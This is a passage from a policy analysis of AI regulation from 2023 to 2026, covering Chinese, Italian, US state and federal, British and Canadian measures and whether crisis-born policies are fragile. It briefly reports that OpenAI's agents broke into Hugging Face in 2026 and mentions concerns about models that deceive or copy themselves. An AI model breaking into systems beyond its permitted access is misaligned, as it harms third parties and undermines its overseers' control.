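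The measures are still called interim, but the government has added substantially to them. In February 2024 a standards committee published detailed guidance for the security assessment. The guidance lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample of these acceptably. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Further rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

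Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. In an October 2023 draft of the guidance, the committee also urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the tests do not focus on these dangers. The measures have therefore lasted mainly as a way to control content. China's planned general law on AI appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

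### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy acted even faster than China because its data protection authority, the Garante, did not need a new law. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. A fault ten days earlier had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

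OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data. The ban lasted about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

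The fine failed, but the ban had already partly achieved its purpose, since OpenAI changed its service within a month. The authority kept its power to act and used it again in January 2025 to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The case had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it is a useful example of how quickly a regulator can respond to a new technology if a general law already covers part of the problem.

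### The American bills that went nowhere

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime in September. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body, which could audit them and refuse them a licence.

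Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 so that senators could learn about AI before writing laws. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, as did trade union and civil rights leaders. Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research but left most of the regulatory questions to Senate committees, which did not produce a law on advanced models.

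The forums took up much of the period when senators were most interested in AI. Schumer could argue that a law written in June 2023 by people who did not understand AI might have been bad. But by the time his report came out, a presidential election was six months away. Industry support had also weakened by the following year. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

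### The British promise and the Canadian bill

The Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit thought it was too early to legislate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he wanted to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the UK institute more independence.

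British newspapers reported early in 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. The government has still not introduced it, so the institute continues to rely on voluntary access. In November 2023, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a separate bill to create an AI authority. It passed the House of Lords, then lapsed when Sunak called an election.

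Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, as part of a larger bill on privacy. While the bill was pending, the government published a voluntary code for companies on advanced generative AI in September 2023, and that November it proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The bill died on 6 January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would not bring it back in full.

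The Canadian code was meant to apply until the planned law was in place, much as the White House had described its own commitments as a bridge. More than 40 organisations signed the code, though most do not develop frontier models. Organisations can still sign it, but the law has not been enacted.

Legislatures that already had a suitable bill or law were better placed in 2023 than those that had to start from nothing. The EU could add a chapter to a proposal it was already negotiating, China had earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media, and Italy could use European privacy law. Having a bill was not enough in Canada, where the government combined AI with a disputed privacy reform and lacked a majority to pass both.

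### The 10^26 threshold in state law

California state senator Scott Wiener put Biden's threshold into a bill in February 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down and could have faced lawsuits for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing partly that a rule based on size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

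Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, so his objection to compute thresholds cannot have been decisive. The newer law relies mostly on publication and reporting. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for catastrophes. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, as well as for the original training, toward its threshold. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks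 from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework makes a company's promises enforceable. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

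New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and replace much of the bill with language based on California's law. The final law applies from 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

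Frontier safety bills have spread beyond California and New York, the two largest Democratic states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed one in 2026. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia used the 10^26 threshold in a bill that required public safety plans and incident reports.

| | Order 14110 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
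| Position in December 2026 | Revoked | Applies | Applies from January 2027 |
| Planned training runs | Report to the federal government | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Safety measures | Confidential description | Published framework | Published framework |
| Incidents | No reporting duty | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Yes | None in the act itself |

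States have brought back mandatory reporting, but in a different form from what Biden's executive order required. Reports under the order were confidential and began before a model was trained. Californians can now read more than they could under the order, though usually not until a model is ready for release. This part of the order had no working replacement until January 1, 2026, when the state requirements began to take effect.

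### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill in May 2025. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to achieve something similar through Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

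The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules may implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's response that neither a president nor the commission has this authority. A president generally cannot cancel a state law by order, so EPIC has a strong case against the executive order. The commission has a stronger argument than the president, because valid federal regulations can override state law, but it would still have to show that Congress gave it the necessary power.

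Pressure stopped or weakened some state measures even without a new law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026) writes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back. Colorado weakened its law on high-risk AI in May while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing, before any court had ruled. The California and New York laws have not been repealed.

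The technology industry mainly argues that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

The complaint is reasonable for a small business that sells an AI product in every state, but much weaker for frontier safety laws, which cover a few very large developers and are deliberately similar. Fiefia, who opposes broad federal override of state laws, told a panel in December 2026 that catastrophic risks crossing state lines were a matter for the federal government. His own bill partly addressed such risks, so he may see state law as a substitute until Congress acts.

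### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that combined federal rules for frontier models with a three-year override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia was among 203 state legislators in 42 states who opposed the override, fearing that companies would use it in court against state protections.

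The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It is based on the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with additional duties for companies that earn and spend more. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three levels:

- **All developers above the threshold** publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
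- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, also retain an organisation licensed by the government to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

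A safeguard is adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a company can claim enormous benefits for almost any advanced model. But the licensed assessor would judge this using unredacted records, and the audit reports would be public apart from redactions. The White House Accord requires neither this kind of assessment nor public audit reports.

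The bill would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, and a company could challenge the decision in court. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds, so the bill might rule out export controls like those of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, if catastrophic risk were the reason for them.

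The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the department to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. This would spare smaller companies as computing power becomes cheaper, but could leave dangerous smaller models uncovered. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction, which seems wiser.

Section 9 of Obernolte and Trahan's July version would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois measures as the kind of law the section targeted. ARI, Brad Carson's advocacy group, objected to this clause in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

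After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill and have a committee take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee on 9 September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*), and Congress has not passed it.

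### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Public interest had therefore returned, this time after several known incidents and not only in response to a new product.

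On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The federal rules would now be a minimum and would override only weaker state laws. Politico reported that she was also adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She has not published the full text. Courts or officials would presumably have to decide which state laws count as stricter, which could be difficult when one law has a shorter deadline and another covers more incidents.

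Proposals tougher than anything in the 2023 Senate debate are also pending. In September Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. If Trahan reintroduces her bill, the new House could pass it with Democratic votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans there would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has asked for a single, minimally burdensome national standard, but Trahan's revised bill would let New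 York and California keep stricter standards.

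## Whether measures born of surprise are more fragile than others

By the end of 2025, President Biden's executive order and OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team had lost their function. Of the other thirteen main measures from the surprise window, six were continuing, six were diluted, and the effect of Canada's voluntary code was unclear. A year later, the US government had partly revived the function of Biden's order, while three of the diluted measures had weakened further. The table lists each measure's formal status first, then its function.

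| Measure | Instrument | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Revoked; mostly lost | Revoked; partly revived |
| US institute | Office in an agency | Renamed; diluted | Renamed again; diluted further |
| UK institute | Office in a ministry | Renamed; diluted | Renamed; diluted |
| White House commitments | Company promises | In force; diluted | In force; diluted |
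| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Amended; diluted | Amended; diluted further |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Amended; diluted | Amended; diluted |
| Computing power for Superalignment | Company promise | Never completed; lost | Never completed; lost |
| Bletchley Declaration and later summits | Government pledge | In force; diluted | In force; diluted further |
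| Bletchley understanding on testing | Government and company pledge | In force; continuing | In force; continuing |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned report | Renamed; continuing | Renamed; continuing |
| G7 code of conduct | Government code for companies | In force; continuing | In force; continuing |
| UN advisory body | Temporary body | Completed; continuing through successors | Completed; continuing through successors |
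| EU chapter on general-purpose models | Statute | In force; continuing | In force; continuing |
| China's Interim Measures | Rules issued by agencies | In force; continuing | In force; continuing |
| Canada's voluntary code | Government code for companies | In force; unclear | In force; unclear |
| **Total** | | **12 still exist; 6 continuing, 6 diluted, 2 lost, 1 unclear** | **12 still exist; 6 continuing, 6 diluted, 1 partly revived, 1 lost, 1 unclear** |

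The table excludes bills that no legislature passed. It also excludes Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, because that was a temporary order under an older privacy law. Executive Order 14110 counts as one measure, although some parts of it survived in weaker form.

Both sets of binding rules were continuing in December 2026, while none of the four measures that depended on companies' own promises and policies had kept its full strength. The type of measure therefore seems to matter, but this does not yet show whether surprise does. Companies might drop carefully considered promises just as readily, and presidents might revoke slowly prepared orders just as often.

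### Why surprise might make a measure fragile

Governments and companies may be more likely to end or weaken a measure they adopted during a burst of public attention than a comparable one they adopted slowly. Scholars of politics and law have suggested several reasons why this might be true and some why it might not.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon wrote that the problems officials pay attention to, the proposals specialists work out, and the political mood usually develop separately. A policy window opens when all three line up. It closes quickly, so people with a proposal keep it ready and wait for a suitable problem. If Kingdon is right, a measure can be adopted suddenly without having been designed hastily. Researchers had proposed most of the 2023 measures earlier. The weakness is in a measure's support, because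 some supporters may lose interest once the window closes.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described how such interest fades. The public becomes alarmed about a problem, expects a quick solution, learns what one would cost and loses interest. But Downs thought that programmes founded at the height of attention usually outlast it. One of his examples was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded in 1964 for President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced that office less than three years after the essay appeared, and its successor closed in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, has outlasted both by decades.

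John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, why financial reforms tend to erode. Millions of investors each have a small stake in good regulation and organise only after a crash, while banks always have a large stake and employ lobbyists who keep working after others lose interest. Banks rarely need a law repealed, because they can get exemptions, delays and small budgets for the regulator. In 2018, for example, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. If Coffee is right, we should expect more dilution than repeal, which is also the pattern among the 2023 measures.

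Coffee thought that if legislators waited for calmer times, no reform would pass, because the industry's opponents are strong enough only after a crisis. Roberta Romano of Yale drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. She thought that legislators choose badly in a crisis, so they should give laws passed then an expiry date and review them later.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, found that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangements and gives people reasons to invest in the new ones. When Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had set fares, and the airlines then built new route networks that they did not want to give up. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left Congress free to add new ones, which it did. On this view, the circumstances of adoption matter less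 than the interests that form in the next few years. Some such interests have formed around the US institute, since companies such as OpenAI now want it to have more staff and money.

### How often presidents revoke executive orders

Judging whether the fate of the 2023 measures was unusual requires a base rate, which is how often comparable measures are reversed, whatever their origin. The best data are on executive orders, because the US government keeps a list of what became of each one.

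Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method tracks each order from signature to revocation and counts an order still in force when the data end as having lasted at least that long. The results supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on its own features and partly on how the political climate changes after it is signed.

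Lowande and Poznansky rechecked these data in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found 20 revocations missing and 65 attributed to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, most of the estimated political effects could still be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which other factors they included. The most consistent effect was that of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one in office.

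Lowande and Poznansky extended the data to January 2021, covering about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. Presidents had therefore revoked only about a quarter of the orders. Political reversals were rarer still, because the revocations include more than 360 orders that President Reagan revoked in a single clean-up in 1986, most of which had long since served their purpose.

They also separated orders whose results are hard to undo from the rest. An order setting aside land in Nevada for target practice belongs to the first group, and one setting up an advisory commission belongs to the second. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Most of Order 14110 would fall into the second group, because Biden mainly asked agencies to write rules, reports and guidance. The shared computing pilot, which moved machines and money, was the part Trump's administration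 disturbed least.

The chance that an order would be revoked during the next full presidential term averaged 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. By this historical standard, the revocation of Order 14110 was unusual.

*Between Two Fires*, an academic manuscript on when presidents change earlier orders, reports that presidents revoked 31 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21 percent, changing about half in some way. Less than 1 percent of amendments made large changes. The manuscript suggests that a president might revoke an order even if he likes parts of it, because rewriting it extensively takes time and requires agencies to agree on new text, whereas revoking it takes one line. This may help to explain why Trump revoked Order 14110 outright and then asked officials to review what agencies had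 done under it.

None of these studies records whether an order followed a public shock. The closest measure is Lowande and Poznansky's variable for orders issued in wartime. Presidents were less likely to revoke these orders in the following term, by enough that it would reduce an 11 percent chance to about 7 percent. The effect was slightly larger without Franklin Roosevelt's orders. War is a poor substitute for surprise, since several of the wars lasted for years, but the result is some evidence against the idea that orders issued in a crisis are generally fragile.

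There is also a little evidence on haste. Thrower reports in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that orders made during conflict between the president and Congress last longer, which she attributes to better quality and wider agreement. Andrew Rudalevige, who wrote a book on how orders are drafted, suspects that longer deliberation among agencies also makes orders last longer, and has found preliminary support for this. If he is right, a rushed order should be more fragile. But Biden signed Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House, so Thrower's finding would have suggested that it would last longer than it did.

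### How often government agencies disappear

A different base rate applies to the institutes. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of that period. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's abstract gives 62 percent.

An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations and helped create the belief that agencies live forever. Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so he missed any founded after 1923 and closed before 1973.

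Lewis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year will end during that year (the hazard rate). His data contain 251 terminations in about 6,500 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), so the average hazard rate was just under 4 percent. If that rate never changed, half of new agencies would be gone after about 18 years.

In the model, an agency's estimated hazard rate was about 1.7 times as high when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute had about half the rate of those created by executive action.

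Both political factors applied to the US institute from January 2025, when Trump took office with a Republican Congress. By Lewis's estimates, its risk of termination was then more than three times as high as in 2024, when Biden was president and Congress was divided. But even at three times the average risk, or about 12 percent a year, an agency would have a 60 percent chance of surviving a four-year term. The institute's survival is therefore less remarkable than it seemed in early 2025.

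This calculation is rough, partly because Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. The US institute, with a budget of $10 million, might have been one of them. Lewis expected small agencies to be at greater risk, but his estimate of the effect was too imprecise to confirm it.

He counted an agency as terminated only if it lost all its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions together. By this standard, neither AI institute has been terminated, even though the American one has been renamed twice.

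An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Downs had claimed in an earlier book that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 395 agencies and found that the risk starts low, peaks around the fifth year and then falls. In some versions of their model, the peak comes as late as the twelfth year. They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare public failures and, because closing one is expensive and hard to undo, wait until they are fairly sure.

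The two institutes opened in November 2023, and their fifth year will end in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. If they follow the pattern of the older American agencies, their most dangerous period is still ahead, and three years of survival is fairly weak evidence that they will last.

Carpenter and Lewis also compared agencies by who created them. Those that a president created by executive order were the least durable, while those that a department set up by its own order had about a third less risk. The US institute is in the second group.

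### The Biden orders that Trump revoked

Biden signed 162 executive orders, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year than he did* (2025). Trump revoked 67 of them, or 41 percent, through Order 14148 on his first day, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. The order also revoked 11 memoranda. In March, he rescinded 19 more executive actions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 revoked orders after a year and reported this as 62 percent, but 104 of 162 is 64 percent.

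A Biden order was thus more likely than not to be gone within a year, whatever its origin, and the older base rate of 11 percent is a poor guide to 2025. In 2017, during his first term, Trump revoked 11 of President Obama's orders, according to *Between Two Fires*, or 4 percent of the 276 Obama had signed. Surprise at ChatGPT cannot explain why the share rose from 4 to 64 percent.

Biden had helped to establish the practice. Ballotpedia (2024) counts 42 executive orders in his first 100 days and reports that 21 were aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions. (Lawfare gives 42 as the number of Trump's orders that Biden revoked, apparently confusing the two figures.)

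However, the share varies widely from year to year. The table combines the dates in Trump's list with yearly totals from *Chapter 4*, a count by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The total for 2022 is 162 minus the totals for the other years.

| Year signed | Biden's orders | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 77 | 45 | 58% |
| 2022 | 29 | 8 | 28% |
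| 2023 | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| 2024 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| January 2025 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| **Total** | **162** | **67** | **41%** |

Trump revoked only about one in five of Biden's 2023 executive orders on his first day back in office, so the choice of Order 14110 needs a further explanation. According to the list in the Federal Register, the other four he revoked from that year concerned racial equity, the review of regulations, environmental justice and COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers. Trump and his party had campaigned on most of these subjects, and had also named the AI order as one they would repeal. That promise is enough to explain the choice, and it would have applied equally to an AI order that Biden had spent three years preparing.

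Other presidential orders on AI support this reading, because their fate depended on whether the parties agreed, not on whether a shock had preceded them. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019 and one on federal agencies' use of AI in 2020, and Biden left both in place. In January 2025 Biden signed an order on building AI data centres on federal land, and Trump revoked it that July, although it had not followed any sudden public alarm. Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips was not on Trump's list of orders to revoke. Both parties supported such restrictions, and Congress wrote similar ones into law in December 2025.

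Surprise is therefore not needed to explain the revocation of Order 14110. It may still have contributed indirectly, for example by encouraging Biden to put so many subjects into one order that Republicans were bound to dislike some of them. A narrow order on reporting large training runs might have attracted less opposition, but it would have been easier to overlook in 2023, when officials wanted a visible response.

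### Surprise, quick instruments and a change of party

When governments and companies are surprised, they tend to choose measures they can adopt quickly, such as orders, offices and promises, which are also the easiest to undo. Surprise can therefore make the resulting measures more fragile even if it has no effect on how well they are drafted.

A sudden scare often produces weak policy instruments, so it's reasonable to treat the scare as a bad sign when predicting how long a new measure will last. But the people designing a measure can choose its instrument, and they should care more about that choice than about the surprise. The EU responded to its surprise by adding a chapter to a law, and that chapter has kept to its timetable.

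The United States also had a reason besides surprise to use quick instruments. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, so Biden would have had difficulty passing an AI law even without time pressure.

The infrastructure law of 2021 helps to separate the effect of the legal instrument from that of other circumstances. The law and Biden's order on how to carry it out came from the same president in the same month and served the same policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day, but the law was still intact a year later, according to The Washington Times. The administration did hold back some of the money, so being a statute protected the law's text better than its function.

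The same president created Order 14110 and the US institute in response to the same surprise, and no statute protected either. Both then faced a hostile successor, Trump, who revoked the order but kept the institute. He had promised to repeal the order, whereas the institute had a small budget, did work useful for national security and had the support of the companies it tested. A change of party is therefore most dangerous to measures that the new government has a particular reason to attack.

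In the UK, Labour kept the institute it inherited, so a measure born of surprise and created through a quick instrument can survive a change of party. This was an easier test than the American one, because Labour was not hostile to the institute's work. Even without a hostile government, though, the institute lost its work on bias.

Party change explains only some of the outcomes in the table. It clearly affected Order 14110, the US institute and the White House commitments, three of the eight measures lost or diluted by the end of 2025. American pressure may also have weakened the summit texts. But OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team by May 2024, six months before the election, and the changes to company policies have more to do with competition.

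The company policies fit Coffee's account rather well. The companies wrote them while the public was paying attention, and the firms that found the rules expensive were still there afterwards. Here they could also change the rules themselves, without lobbying anyone. After the agents' break-ins of 2026, the same companies paused some training and agreed to new commitments, as one would expect if a new scare had restarted the cycle.

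AI measures that took longer to develop have not clearly done better. NIST's risk framework is under revision, the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, and Canada's AI bill never became law. These three differ from the 2023 measures in many ways besides speed, but they make it hard to argue that more time alone would have protected the 2023 measures.

### Crisis measures that lasted

Outside AI, some of the most durable American regulation began in a crisis. Congress created federal deposit insurance in June 1933, a few months after a wave of bank failures forced the president to close every bank in the country. It passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people the previous autumn. Both are still in force and have become stronger over time.

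Crisis measures can outlast their original expiry dates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act a limit of about four years, but it kept renewing some of them until 2020.

Voluntary measures can also last. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects its members' plants. Operators feared that an accident at one plant could lead the government to close all of them, so each had a reason to want the others inspected. The institute's ratings also affected what operators paid for insurance, and a federal regulator could act if they ignored its advice. No inspector, insurer or regulator enforced the White House commitments of 2023.

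Slow preparation and broad support do not guarantee that a law will last. In one of Patashnik's cases, Congress passed a law in 1988 to protect older Americans from very large medical bills, after long debate and with large majorities from both parties. It repealed most of the law the following year because many pensioners objected to paying for it.

These examples show that crisis measures are not always fragile, but we can't use them to estimate how often such measures fail. People remember deposit insurance because it lasted, and they have mostly forgotten the emergency measures that failed. Kaufman's study of agencies had the same bias. A fair comparison would need a list of laws compiled without knowing what became of them.

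There is a good deal of theory on this question but very little direct testing, and no large study of this kind seems to exist. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major US laws last before Congress amends them, and Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long federal programmes last before they are terminated. Both groups concentrated on party control and other political conditions, not on whether a law or programme had followed a shock.

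### What fifteen cases cannot show

Two losses out of fifteen is 13 percent. If the measures were independent draws from a larger group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. That range includes the 11 percent chance that an executive order will be revoked in the next presidential term and the 25 percent chance that it will be revoked over its lifetime. The real uncertainty is greater, because the measures are not independent.

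Order 14110 alone is even weaker evidence about the effect of surprise. Suppose Trump would have revoked 80 percent of surprise-born Biden orders within a year, compared with the 64 percent he revoked overall. One revocation would then be only 1.25 times as likely as if surprise made no difference. If the baseline were instead the 21 percent of 2023 orders he revoked on his first day, the ratio would be almost four, but his campaign promise could also explain a first-day revocation.

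The count of diluted measures is less certain than the count of lost ones, because deciding whether a policy has weakened requires judgement. A stricter reader might also classify the G7 code or the understanding on testing as diluted. No equally detailed count of dilution exists for ordinary measures, but about half of all executive orders from 1949 to 2013 were eventually changed in some way. Six diluted measures out of fifteen would therefore not be surprising even if all fifteen had been adopted in quiet years.

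Measures that failed before adoption are also missing. The US Senate's licensing proposal and Britain's promised AI bill came out of the same period of attention to AI, and neither became law. Including them would make surprise seem less likely to lead to policy, but it would not make the adopted measures any less durable.

Researchers could test the hypothesis much better with the existing data on executive orders. They would have to mark which orders followed a public shock, without looking at what happened to the orders later, and then compare each of those with others the same president signed that year. Trump's Order 14409 would count as one that followed a shock, since it came after the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. A president from another party could take office as early as January 2029 and would then have to decide whether to keep it.

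## What reversal does and does not show about calibration

President Trump had promised to repeal Order 14110 whatever its merits, so the revocation is poor evidence that President Biden had overreacted. A better question is how well the response was calibrated, meaning how closely its strength matched the size of the risk. The answer may differ depending on whether we use the evidence available at the time or judge in hindsight. For example, a family that buys fire insurance has not made a mistake just because it never has a fire.

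Given the evidence available in 2023, the reporting and testing measures were reasonable. Whether they still look reasonable in hindsight depends on the risk. Officials were right to worry about cyberattacks, the evidence on biological weapons is still unclear, and the worst harm from synthetic media was not the one they had mainly prepared for.

### Over-reaction and under-reaction

The political scientist Moshe Maor has written much of the research on policies that are too strong or too weak. In *Policy overreaction* (2012), he complained that scholars of policy success had neglected policies that do too much or come too soon. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines an over-reaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014) defines an under-reaction as a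 systematically slow or insufficient response to a growing risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, so he treats over-reaction as both a fact and a matter of interpretation. His definition is realistic about politics but hard to apply to Order 14110, because it counts both the large costs that Republicans perceived and the large benefits that Democrats perceived.

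*Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) offers a stricter test, which is whether people made proportionate and timely use of the knowledge and means available to them. Meyer separates errors that someone could have avoided from those that became visible only later, and warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what anyone could have known beforehand. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, for example, the World Health Organization correctly judged how far the virus would spread but was slow to recognise that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted as a result.

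Meyer also distinguishes between misjudging how likely or severe a threat is and responding on the wrong scale, in the wrong way or at the wrong time. A government can make opposite mistakes at once, so Biden's order could have been too early for one risk and too weak for another.

### What officials knew in 2023

There was little direct evidence in 2023 that AI models were already dangerous. Outside testers found before GPT-4's release that it could not copy itself and gather resources on its own. In January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order, the American research institute RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet.

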